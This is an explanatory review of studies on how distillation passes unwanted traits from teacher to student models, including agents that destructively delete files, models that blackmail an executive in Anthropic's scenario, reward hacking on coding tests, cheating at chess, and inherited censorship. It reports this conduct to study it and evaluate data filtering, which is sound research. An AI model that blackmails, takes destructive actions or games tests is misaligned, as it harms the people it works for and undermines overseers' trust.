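Part of this increase may come from the distillation itself, since a student that has seen only one-line plans may use the first tool that seems to fit. To test this, the researchers trained control students on runs from a clean teacher in the same format. These students ended 11.2% of episodes in destruction. The rate for the biased teachers' students was 27.5 percentage points higher than the untouched model's. Distillation in this format accounts for about 5 of those points, and the biased teacher appears to add about 23. The gap was similar, at 20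 points, for the first action in these longer episodes, which was destructive 24.9% of the time for the biased teachers' students and 4.9% for the control students.

The student's rate of destructive first choices on the ambiguous tasks varied widely around these averages, from 8.8% to 59.8% depending on the seed. Even the lowest rate is well above the untouched model's 1.2%, so the direction of the effect looks fairly reliable, but its size is hard to predict. A developer who repeated the procedure once could end up with a student that is slightly careless or one that makes a destructive first choice in most ambiguous tasks.

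The researchers also tried TerminalBench, a set of realistic tasks in a command-line environment. The student acted destructively in 2 of 26 tasks (7.7%) and the untouched model in none. This result adds little to the case. If two of the 52 attempts across both models had gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the teacher, both would have been the student's about a quarter of the time. The researchers also filtered the data differently here, rewriting the bad commands instead of discarding the runs.

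### Other pairs of models and a harmless habit

The first version of the paper reported much larger effects, on a test of only 20 ambiguous tasks. It also covered more pairs of models and a second habit. In the experiment on the second habit, the agent typed its own commands in Bash, a standard command line, instead of choosing from a list of tools. The teacher had learned to try `chmod` first, which changes who may read or edit a file, when alternatives such as `chown`, which changes the file's owner, might work as well or better. The habit isn't dangerous in itself, but Dang and colleagues wanted to know whether a student would inherit a preference among valid commands when it could type anything.

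The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each student showed the habit, before and after distillation. One task is worth five points.

| Teacher | Student | Deletion, before | Deletion, after | `chmod` first, before | `chmod` first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 5 | 100 | 5 | 30 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 0 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 5 | 100 | 10 | 55 |
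| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 20 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Llama 8B, harmless | Llama 8B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The main deletion figure is 100% in this version but averages 35.5% in the revised paper, so the other deletion figures are probably too high. The `chmod` results are smaller, but their control is cleaner because distillation from a harmless teacher didn't change the student's habit at all.

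In the cross-family run, a Qwen student learned both habits from a Llama teacher. This is surprising if the habits transfer through meaningless statistical patterns, because number lists mostly fail to transfer preferences between model families. But the only control student in the table is a Llama model. Qwen chose deletion in 20% of tasks before distillation, and without a Qwen student trained on a harmless teacher's outputs, we can't tell how much of the rise to 100% came from the teacher's bias.

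### How a filter can leave a signal

The three biased teachers mentioned deletion so often, even on harmless tasks, that the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of their runs, out of 400 each. It kept nearly all of the control teachers' runs. Besides having different teachers, then, the biased teachers' students trained on far fewer examples than the control students, and probably on a different mix of tasks.

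A hypothetical example shows why the mix of tasks could matter. Suppose 200 of the 400 tasks concern old files and accounts, and the other 200 concern reports. If the biased teacher proposes deletion in 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, the filter leaves 20 runs about old files and accounts and 160 about reports. If a control teacher never proposes deletion, the filter keeps all 200 runs in each group. The control's student then trains on ten times as many examples of an agent handling old files and accounts without deleting them as the biased teacher's student does.

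If something like this happened, the control students had extra practice at the restraint that the test measures. Some of the 20-point gap would then come from safe examples that the filter removed along with the unsafe teacher's other output, rather than from anything hidden in the runs that remained. This can't easily explain the whole effect, since the untouched model had no such practice and still deleted very little. But it could combine with the habit of acting at once. A student that learns to answer every task with one tool call, and rarely sees that call applied to something it might delete, has learned little that would stop it from deleting files when a task is ambiguous.

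A comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an Alignment Forum post, describes another way that filtering can increase the behavior it is meant to remove. The post's experiment used coding problems with one incorrect test case, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a prompt that encouraged cheating, and the researchers kept only the honest ones. They then trained the same model on these solutions without the prompt, and it cheated more than before.

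The commenter guessed that on problems where cheating is awkward, the closest a solution usually gets is to consider cheating and then not do it. If the filter drops the problems where cheating comes naturally, the remaining examples may still push the model toward it. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten solutions for each problem and could often keep an honest one even where cheating was common, which makes a changed mix of problems a weaker explanation for their result. The remaining text also had a more obvious flaw. The written reasoning in half of the solutions mentioned the test cases, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. Training on the same data also made other OpenAI models cheat more than ordinary training on honest solutions did, which suggests that readable content caused part of the increase.

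Selection can pass on a trait even when the teacher writes nothing. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from an existing set of preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. They gave the teacher a system prompt $s$, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and scored each response $r$ to a prompt $p$ by how much more likely the instruction made it:

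$$\Delta_{p,r} = \log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p].$$

They kept the pairs in which the better response gained most over the worse one, and trained the student on those. The student answered in Spanish even though none of the data was in Spanish. Their explanation, which resembles the one for Long and Paulo's random numbers, is that each example correlates only slightly with the behaviour, but thousands of examples chosen for a positive correlation have a strong effect together. The method also worked when the teacher and student came from different model families.

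This shows that the choice of examples can pass on a trait, but not that it did in the deletion experiment. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose the examples most typical of the behaviour they wanted, whereas a keyword filter removes the most typical ones. Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. One is to train a control student on a harmless teacher's answers to only the tasks left after filtering the biased teacher's runs. The other is to sample the biased teacher repeatedly until nearly every task has a clean run, so that the mix of tasks stays the same.

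### Cutting out the harmful steps

No exact replication of the deletion experiment seems to exist. The nearest independent test is in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 runs in which an agent meets an obstacle and gets past it with a harmful command, such as one that lowers the priority of somebody else's program. Gemini then removed the harmful steps from each run and kept the rest. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the original runs and the edited runs separately, and tested each resulting model in a scenario where an agent can leak confidential information.

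| Training data | Runs ending in a leak (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 |
| Runs with harmful steps | 24.9 |
| The same runs with harmful steps removed | 24.6 |
| Gemini runs harmless from the start | 15.5 |
| Claude runs harmless from the start | 11.0 |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3 |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. The fairest comparison, with the runs that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start, leaves a gap of about nine points. More than half of the increase over the original model therefore appears even when nobody asked for bad behaviour. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread through the whole run, either in the choice and order of tools or in their names and arguments, but does not claim to know which.

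A more ordinary possibility is that the filter itself made the student careless. Gemini was instructed to remove permission checks and resource checks as well as hostile commands, but to leave the opening system prompt, which lists all the agent's tools, unchanged. Some edited runs may therefore show an agent that could check whether it has permission but never does. The instructions for the harmless runs didn't call for checking tools, so the student might have learned this from the contrast between the two sets of runs.

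The result is also limited because each misalignment figure comes from a single scenario prompt, sampled 1,000 times, and a different prompt might give a different ranking. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

*Imprinting* (2026) offers some supporting evidence from ordinary distillation tasks, using a control much like the one in the deletion experiment. In all three cases, students of a teacher that accepted harm scored lower on harm avoidance than students of the unmodified teacher. Students of a harm-avoiding teacher scored higher.

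### Is this subliminal learning?

In the strict sense, subliminal learning requires data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one case of covert influence, a broader term for a student acquiring a bias from data that show little or no trace of it to a human reader or an AI judge. The deletion experiment may count as covert influence, but it is a poor example of subliminal learning in the strict sense, because runs about managing files and records are close in subject to deleting them, and a run can show haste without containing a destructive word.

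The results also suggest that the trace isn't purely statistical. The theory behind the number experiments depends on shared initialisation, so a 3B teacher should influence a 3B student more than an 8B teacher does. Dang and colleagues found the opposite for both habits. The deletion students also had little data, at most 245 short runs. Feng and colleagues found that transfer through number lists grows with the number of different examples, and that students trained with high-rank LoRA barely acquired a preference from 10,000 lists. The deletion students used a lower rank, 16, which favours transfer, and a run isn't equivalent to a number list, but a strong effect from so little data is easier to explain if the runs contain something a reader could recognise.

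An agent's bad habits can still pass to a student through data unrelated to them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment where a model plays against an engine so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They found a steering vector that made a Qwen model cheat in nearly every game, then had the steered model write 100,000 number lists. Students started from the same Qwen model and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the lists. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone did not make the model cheat.

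That experiment used hundreds of times more examples than the deletion experiment, and gave the student the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a different trait, skill at counting letters, from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron, but the student scored 9.5% and its control 9.3%. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models. A statistical trace may therefore contribute when a Llama teacher passes file deletion to a copy of itself, but it poorly explains why a Qwen student picks up the same habit.

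## Habits passed between Gemini models

Researchers gave the owl-loving and file-deleting teachers their traits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, studied unwanted habits that Gemini, Google's main family of language models, already had. The team first wanted to know which stage of training produces Gemini's behaviour on safety tests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, comes after pretraining and before later stages such as reinforcement learning.

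Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only the supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The tests measured how often each model answered harmful requests, refused harmless requests that looked harmful, chose wrongly in dilemmas about alignment, and cheated when asked to speed up a program. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two versions scored much the same throughout, so most of this behaviour seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and little from reinforcement learning.

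The team doesn't extend this claim to other model families and warns that future versions of Gemini may differ. Many of the problems flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms. One commenter suggested instead that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining alone, which this comparison can't show.

If supervised fine-tuning matters this much, the source of the answers matters too. When another model writes them, supervised fine-tuning is sequence distillation. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, also from June 2026, Josh Engels, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and most other models lack. They call the traits hereditary because they can pass from teacher to student even after a filter removes the examples that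 show them.

### Scoring the three traits

Date confusion is doubt that the year is 2026. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’ after refusing to believe it* (2025) describes an early public case, in which Gemini 3 would not accept that it was 2025. The team used 800 prompts that ask for a summary of a document dated 2026. Another model checked both the reasoning and the summary for doubt about the date, and the score is the percentage of responses that contain it.

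The trait may be hard to reproduce outside Google. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) found no expressions of doubt in 64 summaries from each of three public Gemini Flash models, though a test this small could miss a rare habit.

The blackmail test modifies a scenario from Anthropic in which an AI agent reading a company's email learns of an executive's affair and can threaten to reveal it. Google DeepMind calls the scenario highly contrived. The score is the percentage of runs in which a judge model finds blackmail.

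The team measured negative emotion with a test adapted from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026). A user gives the model a task, often an impossible number puzzle, and rejects every answer. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 10, and Google DeepMind reports the average. An apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, and a reply that collapses into capital letters and sad faces scores 9 or 10. In the original test, the average for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

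All three scores depend on a model's judgement. Soligo and colleagues had a second judge rescore 260 replies, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the first judge's. Google DeepMind reports no such check for its judges. A consistent error would affect comparisons between students less than the absolute rates, unless one teacher's writing style misleads the judge more than another's.

### The same prompts with different teachers

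The method compares two ways of making a chat model. One produces Gemini 3 Flash, which has the traits, and the other produces the open model OLMo 3, which doesn't. The two ways use different base models, prompts and answers, and the team swapped these parts to see which ones pass on the traits.

For the main experiment, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on four sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, picked at random from OLMo's fine-tuning data. One was the set that OLMo itself had trained on, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The table describes the results in words because the post shows them mainly in charts.

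| Base model | Prompts | Answers | Date confusion and blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | OLMo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Present | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | OLMo's | OLMo's | Largely gone | About as low as with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers |
| Gemini 3 Flash | OLMo's | Kimi's or GLM's | Broadly follow the teacher | About as low as with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers |
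| OLMo 3 | OLMo's | OLMo's | Absent | Lowest |

Date confusion and blackmail depended on the source of the answers. Changing the answers while keeping the same base model and prompts removed both habits. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

A low blackmail score can also mean that a model failed to notice the opportunity. If an agent blackmails only after noticing that it could, then

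$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices}).$$

The team had a judge check each chain of thought for the moment the model noticed the opportunity. OLMo 3 almost never noticed it, so its clean record is weak evidence of restraint. Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the other students, and was the least likely of them to take it after noticing. The answers therefore changed what the student did with the opportunity, which makes the comparison between students fairer than the one with OLMo 3.

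Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's, whichever teacher answered them. Gemini's prompts may include frustrating tasks that bring out bad answers, or they may leave the model without guidance on how to take criticism. The team did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

The base model seems to matter too, since OLMo 3 scored well below Gemini 3 Flash after both were trained on OLMo's data. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, found similar levels of distress in the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and traced Gemma's problem to its later training. The two teams tested different Google models, so both results could be right.

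The training data contained only single answers, so the teachers may also have had little chance to show distress, which usually appears after several rejections. That can't be the whole explanation, because Conmy passed low mood from Gemma to an unrelated Qwen model using prompts from the same OLMo collection.

### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The team next trained students on mixtures of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and OLMo's. When it chose the source of each answer at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, $f$. It stayed close to the straight line

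$$s(f) = s_{\text{OLMo}} + f\,(s_{\text{Gemini}} - s_{\text{OLMo}}),$$

where $s_{\text{OLMo}}$ and $s_{\text{Gemini}}$ are the scores of students trained entirely on one source. Blackmail was noisier and needed fewer Gemini answers to appear.

For the central experiment, a judge flagged 734 prompts for which either source's answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. The team then compared removing the flagged prompts with answer replacement, which keeps the prompts but uses another model's answers.

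| Flagged prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | OLMo's answers | No |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

The pattern was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts. Gemini's answers to about 5% to 7% of the prompts were enough to pass on the trait. Using OLMo's answers to those prompts instead was enough to prevent it, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

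Google DeepMind describes these sets of prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Necessary" is too strong, because the last row of the table shows the trait appearing without them, so Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts can also pass it on. OLMo's answers must do more than take the place of Gemini's, since removing Gemini's answers without replacing them changes nothing. They probably teach the student a different way to handle dates or roleplay, which overrides what it learns from the rest of the data.

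This resembles the deletion experiment, where the filter may have removed examples of an agent handling old files safely. Filtering removes bad examples but doesn't show the student what to do instead. Similarly, when the team filtered negative emotion out of Gemini's own fine-tuning data, related behaviour took its place.

A filter can also fail because it misses the important examples. Rosser and Lee tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a project that Engels and Nanda supervised. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A judge model chose 6,000 examples to remove, and 5,837 of them were risky financial advice. Misaligned answers fell from 18.72% to zero with this filter and to 13.94% with random removal.

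The same kind of judge did poorly on ordinary OLMo fine-tuning data. For most of the seven habits Rosser and Lee studied, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10% at random. One habit, telling users that their feelings are valid, survived even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording. Most of the habits also appeared in models trained only on coding problems. Refusal was the exception, and filtering did reduce it.

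These results make it less likely that better detection alone would fix filtering. But most of the OLMo habits are common to chatbots, and the starting model had already seen a lot of assistant-like text. Gemini's date confusion differs because the base model largely loses it when OLMo's answers replace Gemini's.

### Eighty-nine prompts that raised blackmail

The other sets of prompts had no more effect on date confusion than their size would predict. Almost every set affected the student's blackmail rate, especially when the team added a few Gemini answers to data that otherwise came from OLMo. The smallest set, 89 prompts from a safety training collection called WildGuardMix, made up less than 1% of the data, but using Gemini's answers to them still raised the blackmail rate.

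This is odd because the judge had chosen the 89 prompts for refusals, which normally signal caution. A possible explanation is that it flagged a prompt if either model refused. Some of Gemini's 89 answers may therefore comply with requests that OLMo refused, in which case the swap would replace OLMo's refusals with compliant answers. The post doesn't report how often this happened.

This result is also less certain than the roleplay result. The team chose this set after an earlier experiment on parts of OLMo's data had pointed to it, and blackmail scores were noisy even in the random mixtures. The team did only four training runs for most sets, one for each arrangement in the table, so nobody knows how much the results would change with another seed, and the seed mattered a great deal in the deletion experiment.

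### Seven possible explanations

The team began with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The experiments weaken several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | After the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter and teach the stronger form | Open |
| Meaningless traces in the answers carry the trait (subliminal learning) | Weakened |
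| Fine-tuning teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it takes on traits it linked with Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened |
| The answers as a whole suggest an assistant that would also have the trait | Open, with mild support |
| The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, but open for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, however good the answers are | Weakened, but open for negative emotion |
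| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Weakened, but pretraining may contribute to negative emotion |

The last three explanations fit poorly because changing only the answers changed the traits. Under the explanation based on Gemini's identity, fine-tuning simply makes the model more or less like Gemini, so all three traits should rise and fall together, but they don't.

Google DeepMind's case against subliminal learning is that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, while the theorem behind the owl experiment assumes that teacher and student share them. Other experiments support this reasoning. For example, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* found much weaker transfer of hidden traits between different models than within one model. The case isn't conclusive, because Google has distilled earlier Gemini models, and if Gemini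 3 Flash's base model learned from a relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models might have more in common than their different starting weights suggest.

A stronger reason comes from the replacement experiment, where date confusion disappeared after the answers to the 734 prompts about dates were replaced. If a meaningless trace ran evenly through all of Gemini's answers, replacing that many would remove only about 7% of it, and on the straight line above, date confusion would fall by about 7% of the gap between the two sources. The subject of the answers clearly matters, as one would expect if their meaning carries much of the trait.

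### The persona explanation

The idea that individual answers suggest what the whole assistant is like comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text in the voice of many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the assistant to become more like that character.

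Their evidence includes a variation on the insecure-code experiment in which the training prompts ask for insecure code, and the broad misalignment goes away. The code is the same in both cases, but writing it doesn't suggest malice when the user has asked for it.

Bayes' rule shows how this could explain the difference between filtering and answer replacement. Let $A$ be a persona that doubts the date and $B$ one that accepts it. If the answers $y_i$ to the prompts $x_i$ count as independent pieces of evidence, then

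$$\log\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the two personas start out equally likely, Gemini's answers to the date prompts add 4 to the sum, and its other answers add 3. The total of 7 makes persona $A$ 99.9% likely. Deleting the date prompts leaves 3, and $A$ is still 95% likely. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's, which contribute −6, brings the total to −3 and lowers the probability of $A$ to 5%. Replacing the strongest evidence with opposing evidence can therefore change which persona is more likely, even when deleting it has little effect.

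The same arithmetic works without personas. The terms could stand for small changes to the weights, with date prompts causing much larger changes than other prompts. That would be ordinary generalisation from mild examples. Google DeepMind doesn't claim to know which account is right. It treats the smooth rise in the random mixtures as mild evidence for personas, though many small weight changes would also produce a smooth rise. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model covers.

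More specifically, the team suggests that the blackmail may come from roleplay. Gemini tends to roleplay, and a student that learns to play along may treat the blackmail scenario as a story in which blackmail is the expected move. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a related finding from Google DeepMind, that Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test because it treated it as a test of strategic skill. If the team's suggestion is right, the student inherits a readable habit that is harmless in most conversations but leads to blackmail in a contrived one. This would also explain why searching the data for blackmail finds nothing to remove.

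### Using answer replacement in practice

Replacement is harder than filtering because it requires another model without the trait, and that model may pass on unwanted habits of its own. The developer also has to guess which prompts matter. Prompts about dates are an obvious suspect for date confusion, but few people would suspect roleplay prompts as the source of blackmail.

Google DeepMind hasn't tested replacement on Gemini's real fine-tuning prompts. All of its mixtures used 10,000 prompts from OLMo, and every student trained on them started from Gemini 3 Flash's base model. Google DeepMind describes the results as preliminary in its post, which is an informal update. *Imprinting* is a more formal experiment with a similar design. It kept only science and reasoning questions that every teacher had answered correctly, so that all students trained on the same questions. Its data contained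 no harmful requests or refusals, yet the students shifted toward their teachers' attitudes to harm.

The team also suggests that if reinforcement learning gives one model a good habit, developers may be able to pass it to later models by fine-tuning them on that model's answers.

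## Low mood, blackmail and censorship passed between unrelated models

Google DeepMind traced Gemini's habits mainly by training one Gemini model on another's answers. In July 2026, Conmy, then working independently, tested whether similar traits pass between models from different companies. Conmy released the code and the trained models, so other researchers can repeat the work without access to a company's training pipeline.

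The three experiments use nearly the same method. A teacher with a known trait answers 20,000 prompts, sampled the same way as those in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. Conmy then uses LoRA to fine-tune a student from another model family on the answers, usually in one pass with a high learning rate. For the experiment on low mood, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student about $30.

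Because teacher and student have different starting weights, subliminal learning in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation. Using LoRA may make the effects larger. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with deliberately planted traits, full fine-tuning passed on less than LoRA did at any rank.

### Low mood from Gemma to Qwen

The first teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which Soligo and colleagues had found to be easily distressed. The student was the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. Conmy measured distress with the 0-to-10 test from *Gemma Needs Help*. Before training, a judge model removed every example that scored 1 or more (1,011 of the 20,000).

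The student still averaged 0.68. The effect was mild, since most of its non-zero scores were low and it was much less distressed than Gemma. But it scored well above a control student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Students of Gemma also scored higher per character of text, so they did not seem more distressed merely because they wrote more.

A stricter filter hardly helped. Conmy ran the judge three times and removed all 1,988 examples that any run had flagged. The average fell only to 0.63, and the results for different seeds overlapped. Of the 977 extra examples, 93% never scored above 2, so the first filter had already removed almost all the clear cases. Most of the remaining low mood must come from answers in which the judge detected no negative emotion.

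It is also possible that the student learned to identify as Gemma and imitated descriptions of Google's models in its training data. Conmy retrained the student without any answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name. Its answers were just as gloomy, although it no longer identified itself as Gemma when asked who it was.

That second check was necessary because a student can pick up an identity from its teacher's answers. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a forum post, reports that a model called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect.

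Conmy's test rules out the simple version of the identity explanation. The timing also counts against it, because Alibaba released the Qwen base model shortly before the paper on Gemma's distress appeared. But the student could still have recognised a gloomy kind of assistant from the tone of the answers without connecting it to a name.

### Blackmail from Gemma to Nemotron

The teacher for blackmail was the newer Gemma 4 31B. Conmy used a version of Anthropic's scenario in which the agent's explicit goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's plans. Gemma 4 blackmailed the executive in nearly every run.

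The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already gone through chat training. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (4.7%) before distillation and in 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterwards. The three training seeds gave rates between 21% and 31%, a much narrower spread than in the file-deletion experiment. Almost all of the increase appeared in the version with the conflicting goal.

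Conmy then repeated the central comparison from *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. A search found 844 prompts (4.2%) that seemed to involve roleplay.

| Treatment of the 844 roleplay prompts | Runs with blackmail (%) |
|---|---|
| Keep Gemma 4's answers | 25.8 |
| Delete the prompts | 26.2 |
| Replace the answers with Qwen 3.5 9B's | 8.7 |

Deleting the prompts made no difference, but replacing answers removed most of the increase. This confirms the Gemini result with a different teacher, student and source of clean answers. The student with replaced answers is also a partial control. It had the same amount of training in the same format, and about 96% of its answers still came from Gemma 4, so the training format alone cannot explain a rate of 26%.

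The blackmail habit did not pass to two smaller students. The base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, which had picked up low mood from Gemma 3, blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma 4's answers. In one run it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent a single message warning about the company's strategy. Nemotron often considered using the affair even when it decided against it.

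Conmy wondered whether Nemotron's chat training had made it better at using tools and reasoning through the scenario. The transcripts give little support for this, since both students used tools inconsistently and engaged with the task.

The other small student, Llama 3.2 3B, is a poor test. In the first attempt it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of various employees and never sent one as the agent. Conmy changed the format to prevent this, but then 28 of 60 responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting marks. Under the conflicting goal, one response in 30 proposed blackmail, compared with none from the untrained model. The student may be too incoherent to carry out a blackmail plan, so its low rate does not show that the trait failed to pass.

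### Censorship from Qwen to Llama

The third trait was political censorship. Conmy used 90 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, taken from Casademunt and colleagues' test set. For each question, a judge compared the answer with a list of documented facts and counted how many the model actively denied, so a refusal did not count as a lie. The teacher was the chat version of Qwen 3.5 9B, which denied about 44% of the facts.

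Qwen's base version already showed a good deal of censorship, so Conmy chose the base version of Llama 3.2 3B as the student. Before distillation, Llama denied about 1% of the facts. Conmy used a classifier to remove every training example that touched on a subject sensitive in China, which took out only four of the 20,000. The student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts.

Blackmail depended heavily on a recognisable group of prompts, but censorship had almost no such prompts to remove, so it must have come from Qwen's answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work by Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. If so, the filter was too narrow, and the student may have learned a habit visible in those answers, such as siding with official accounts, and then applied it to China.

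The identity explanation is harder to rule out for censorship than for low mood, because Conmy's test of it covered only low mood. A Llama student that identified as Qwen or another Chinese assistant might censor its answers because its pretraining data included text about Chinese censorship.

The 1% starting rate may also exaggerate the change. A base model hasn't learned to answer questions as an assistant does, so it may make few definite claims of any kind. After training, a small model may state falsehoods more confidently about every subject. Asking similar questions about other countries would help separate censorship from ordinary error.

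Conmy also added 660 new prompts about China to the original 20,000, making up about 3% of the training data. With Qwen's answers to these prompts, the student denied 48% of the facts, slightly more than its teacher did. With answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects, the rate fell to about 5%, near that of the honest models Conmy used for comparison.

Training a model on honest answers about China unsurprisingly makes it more honest about China. Conmy compares this kind of repair to whack-a-mole. It works on a trait the developer already knows about, but does not remove whatever in the other 20,000 answers produced the censorship.

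### A finance student that stayed uncensored

In the same month, the company CTGT reached the opposite result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the main student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT distilled only financial reasoning, then tested both models for censorship.

CTGT ran the teacher on its own machines because companies that host a model can add their own moderation. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's earlier model R1 is censored even without such moderation, because the censorship is in the weights that people download.

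The test pairs each question about China with a similar question about another country. One pair covers the killings at Tiananmen and at Gwangju in South Korea, and another covers labour transfers in Xinjiang and forced cotton picking in Uzbekistan. Four models from different American companies score every answer for censorship. The average difference in scores within pairs separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss hard subjects.

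The table shows the average scores on the 76 political pairs, where a higher score means more censorship. CTGT calculated the gaps pair by pair and left out a few invalid pairs, so some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the two averages.

| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
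| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

Another 76 pairs covered politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02, while the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps between 2.58 and 3.94. A transfer of a point or two could go unnoticed in data like these, but not one close to the teacher's level.

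CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, since it offers finance models made this way and advertises their low cost on the same page as the experiment. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the research helps American companies make the case for using Chinese models or distilling from them. The headline overstates the experiment, because CTGT trained a different model that was not censored to begin with and did not undo any censorship in DeepSeek's model.

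CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so the test is easy to check. The student is harder to check because the company released the weights of a 20-billion-parameter finance model but offers the 120-billion-parameter one only through an online playground, according to its Hacker News announcement, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

### Why the censorship results differ

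The most likely reason is the choice of prompts. Conmy's prompts cover the wide range of subjects in a general chat model's training data, while CTGT's are about financial reasoning. A commenter on the Hacker News announcement asked whether the result was obvious for such a narrow subject. Even a heavily censored model is unlikely to calculate bond yields differently from any other model. Llama may have picked up the censorship from general political answers, and a finance dataset would contain hardly any of them.

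The students also began in very different states. Llama's base version had no settled way of answering questions, so it had to learn how an assistant behaves from Qwen's answers. GPT-OSS-120B was already a finished assistant that answered questions about China as openly as the matched questions, and nothing in the finance data trained it to do otherwise. But chat training alone does not protect a student, since Nemotron had also gone through it and still picked up blackmail. On present evidence, the range of prompts therefore seems to matter more than the state of the student.

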